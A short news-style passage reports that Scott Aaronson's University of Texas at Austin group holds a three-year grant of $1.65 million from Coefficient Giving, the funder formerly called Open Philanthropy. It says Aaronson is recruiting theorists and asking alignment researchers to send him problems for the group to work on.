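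Aaronson's group at the University of Texas at Austin has a grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures lists the grant as $1.65 million over three years, which is enough for a small team of students and postdoctoral researchers. Aaronson is looking for people to join the group and for problems they can work on. After several years in the field, he says he still has no "systematic answer" to what theorists can do for alignment, only separate problems where theory has helped or might help. He has asked alignment researchers to send him more problems, and hopes the group can act as a kind of consultancy for them.
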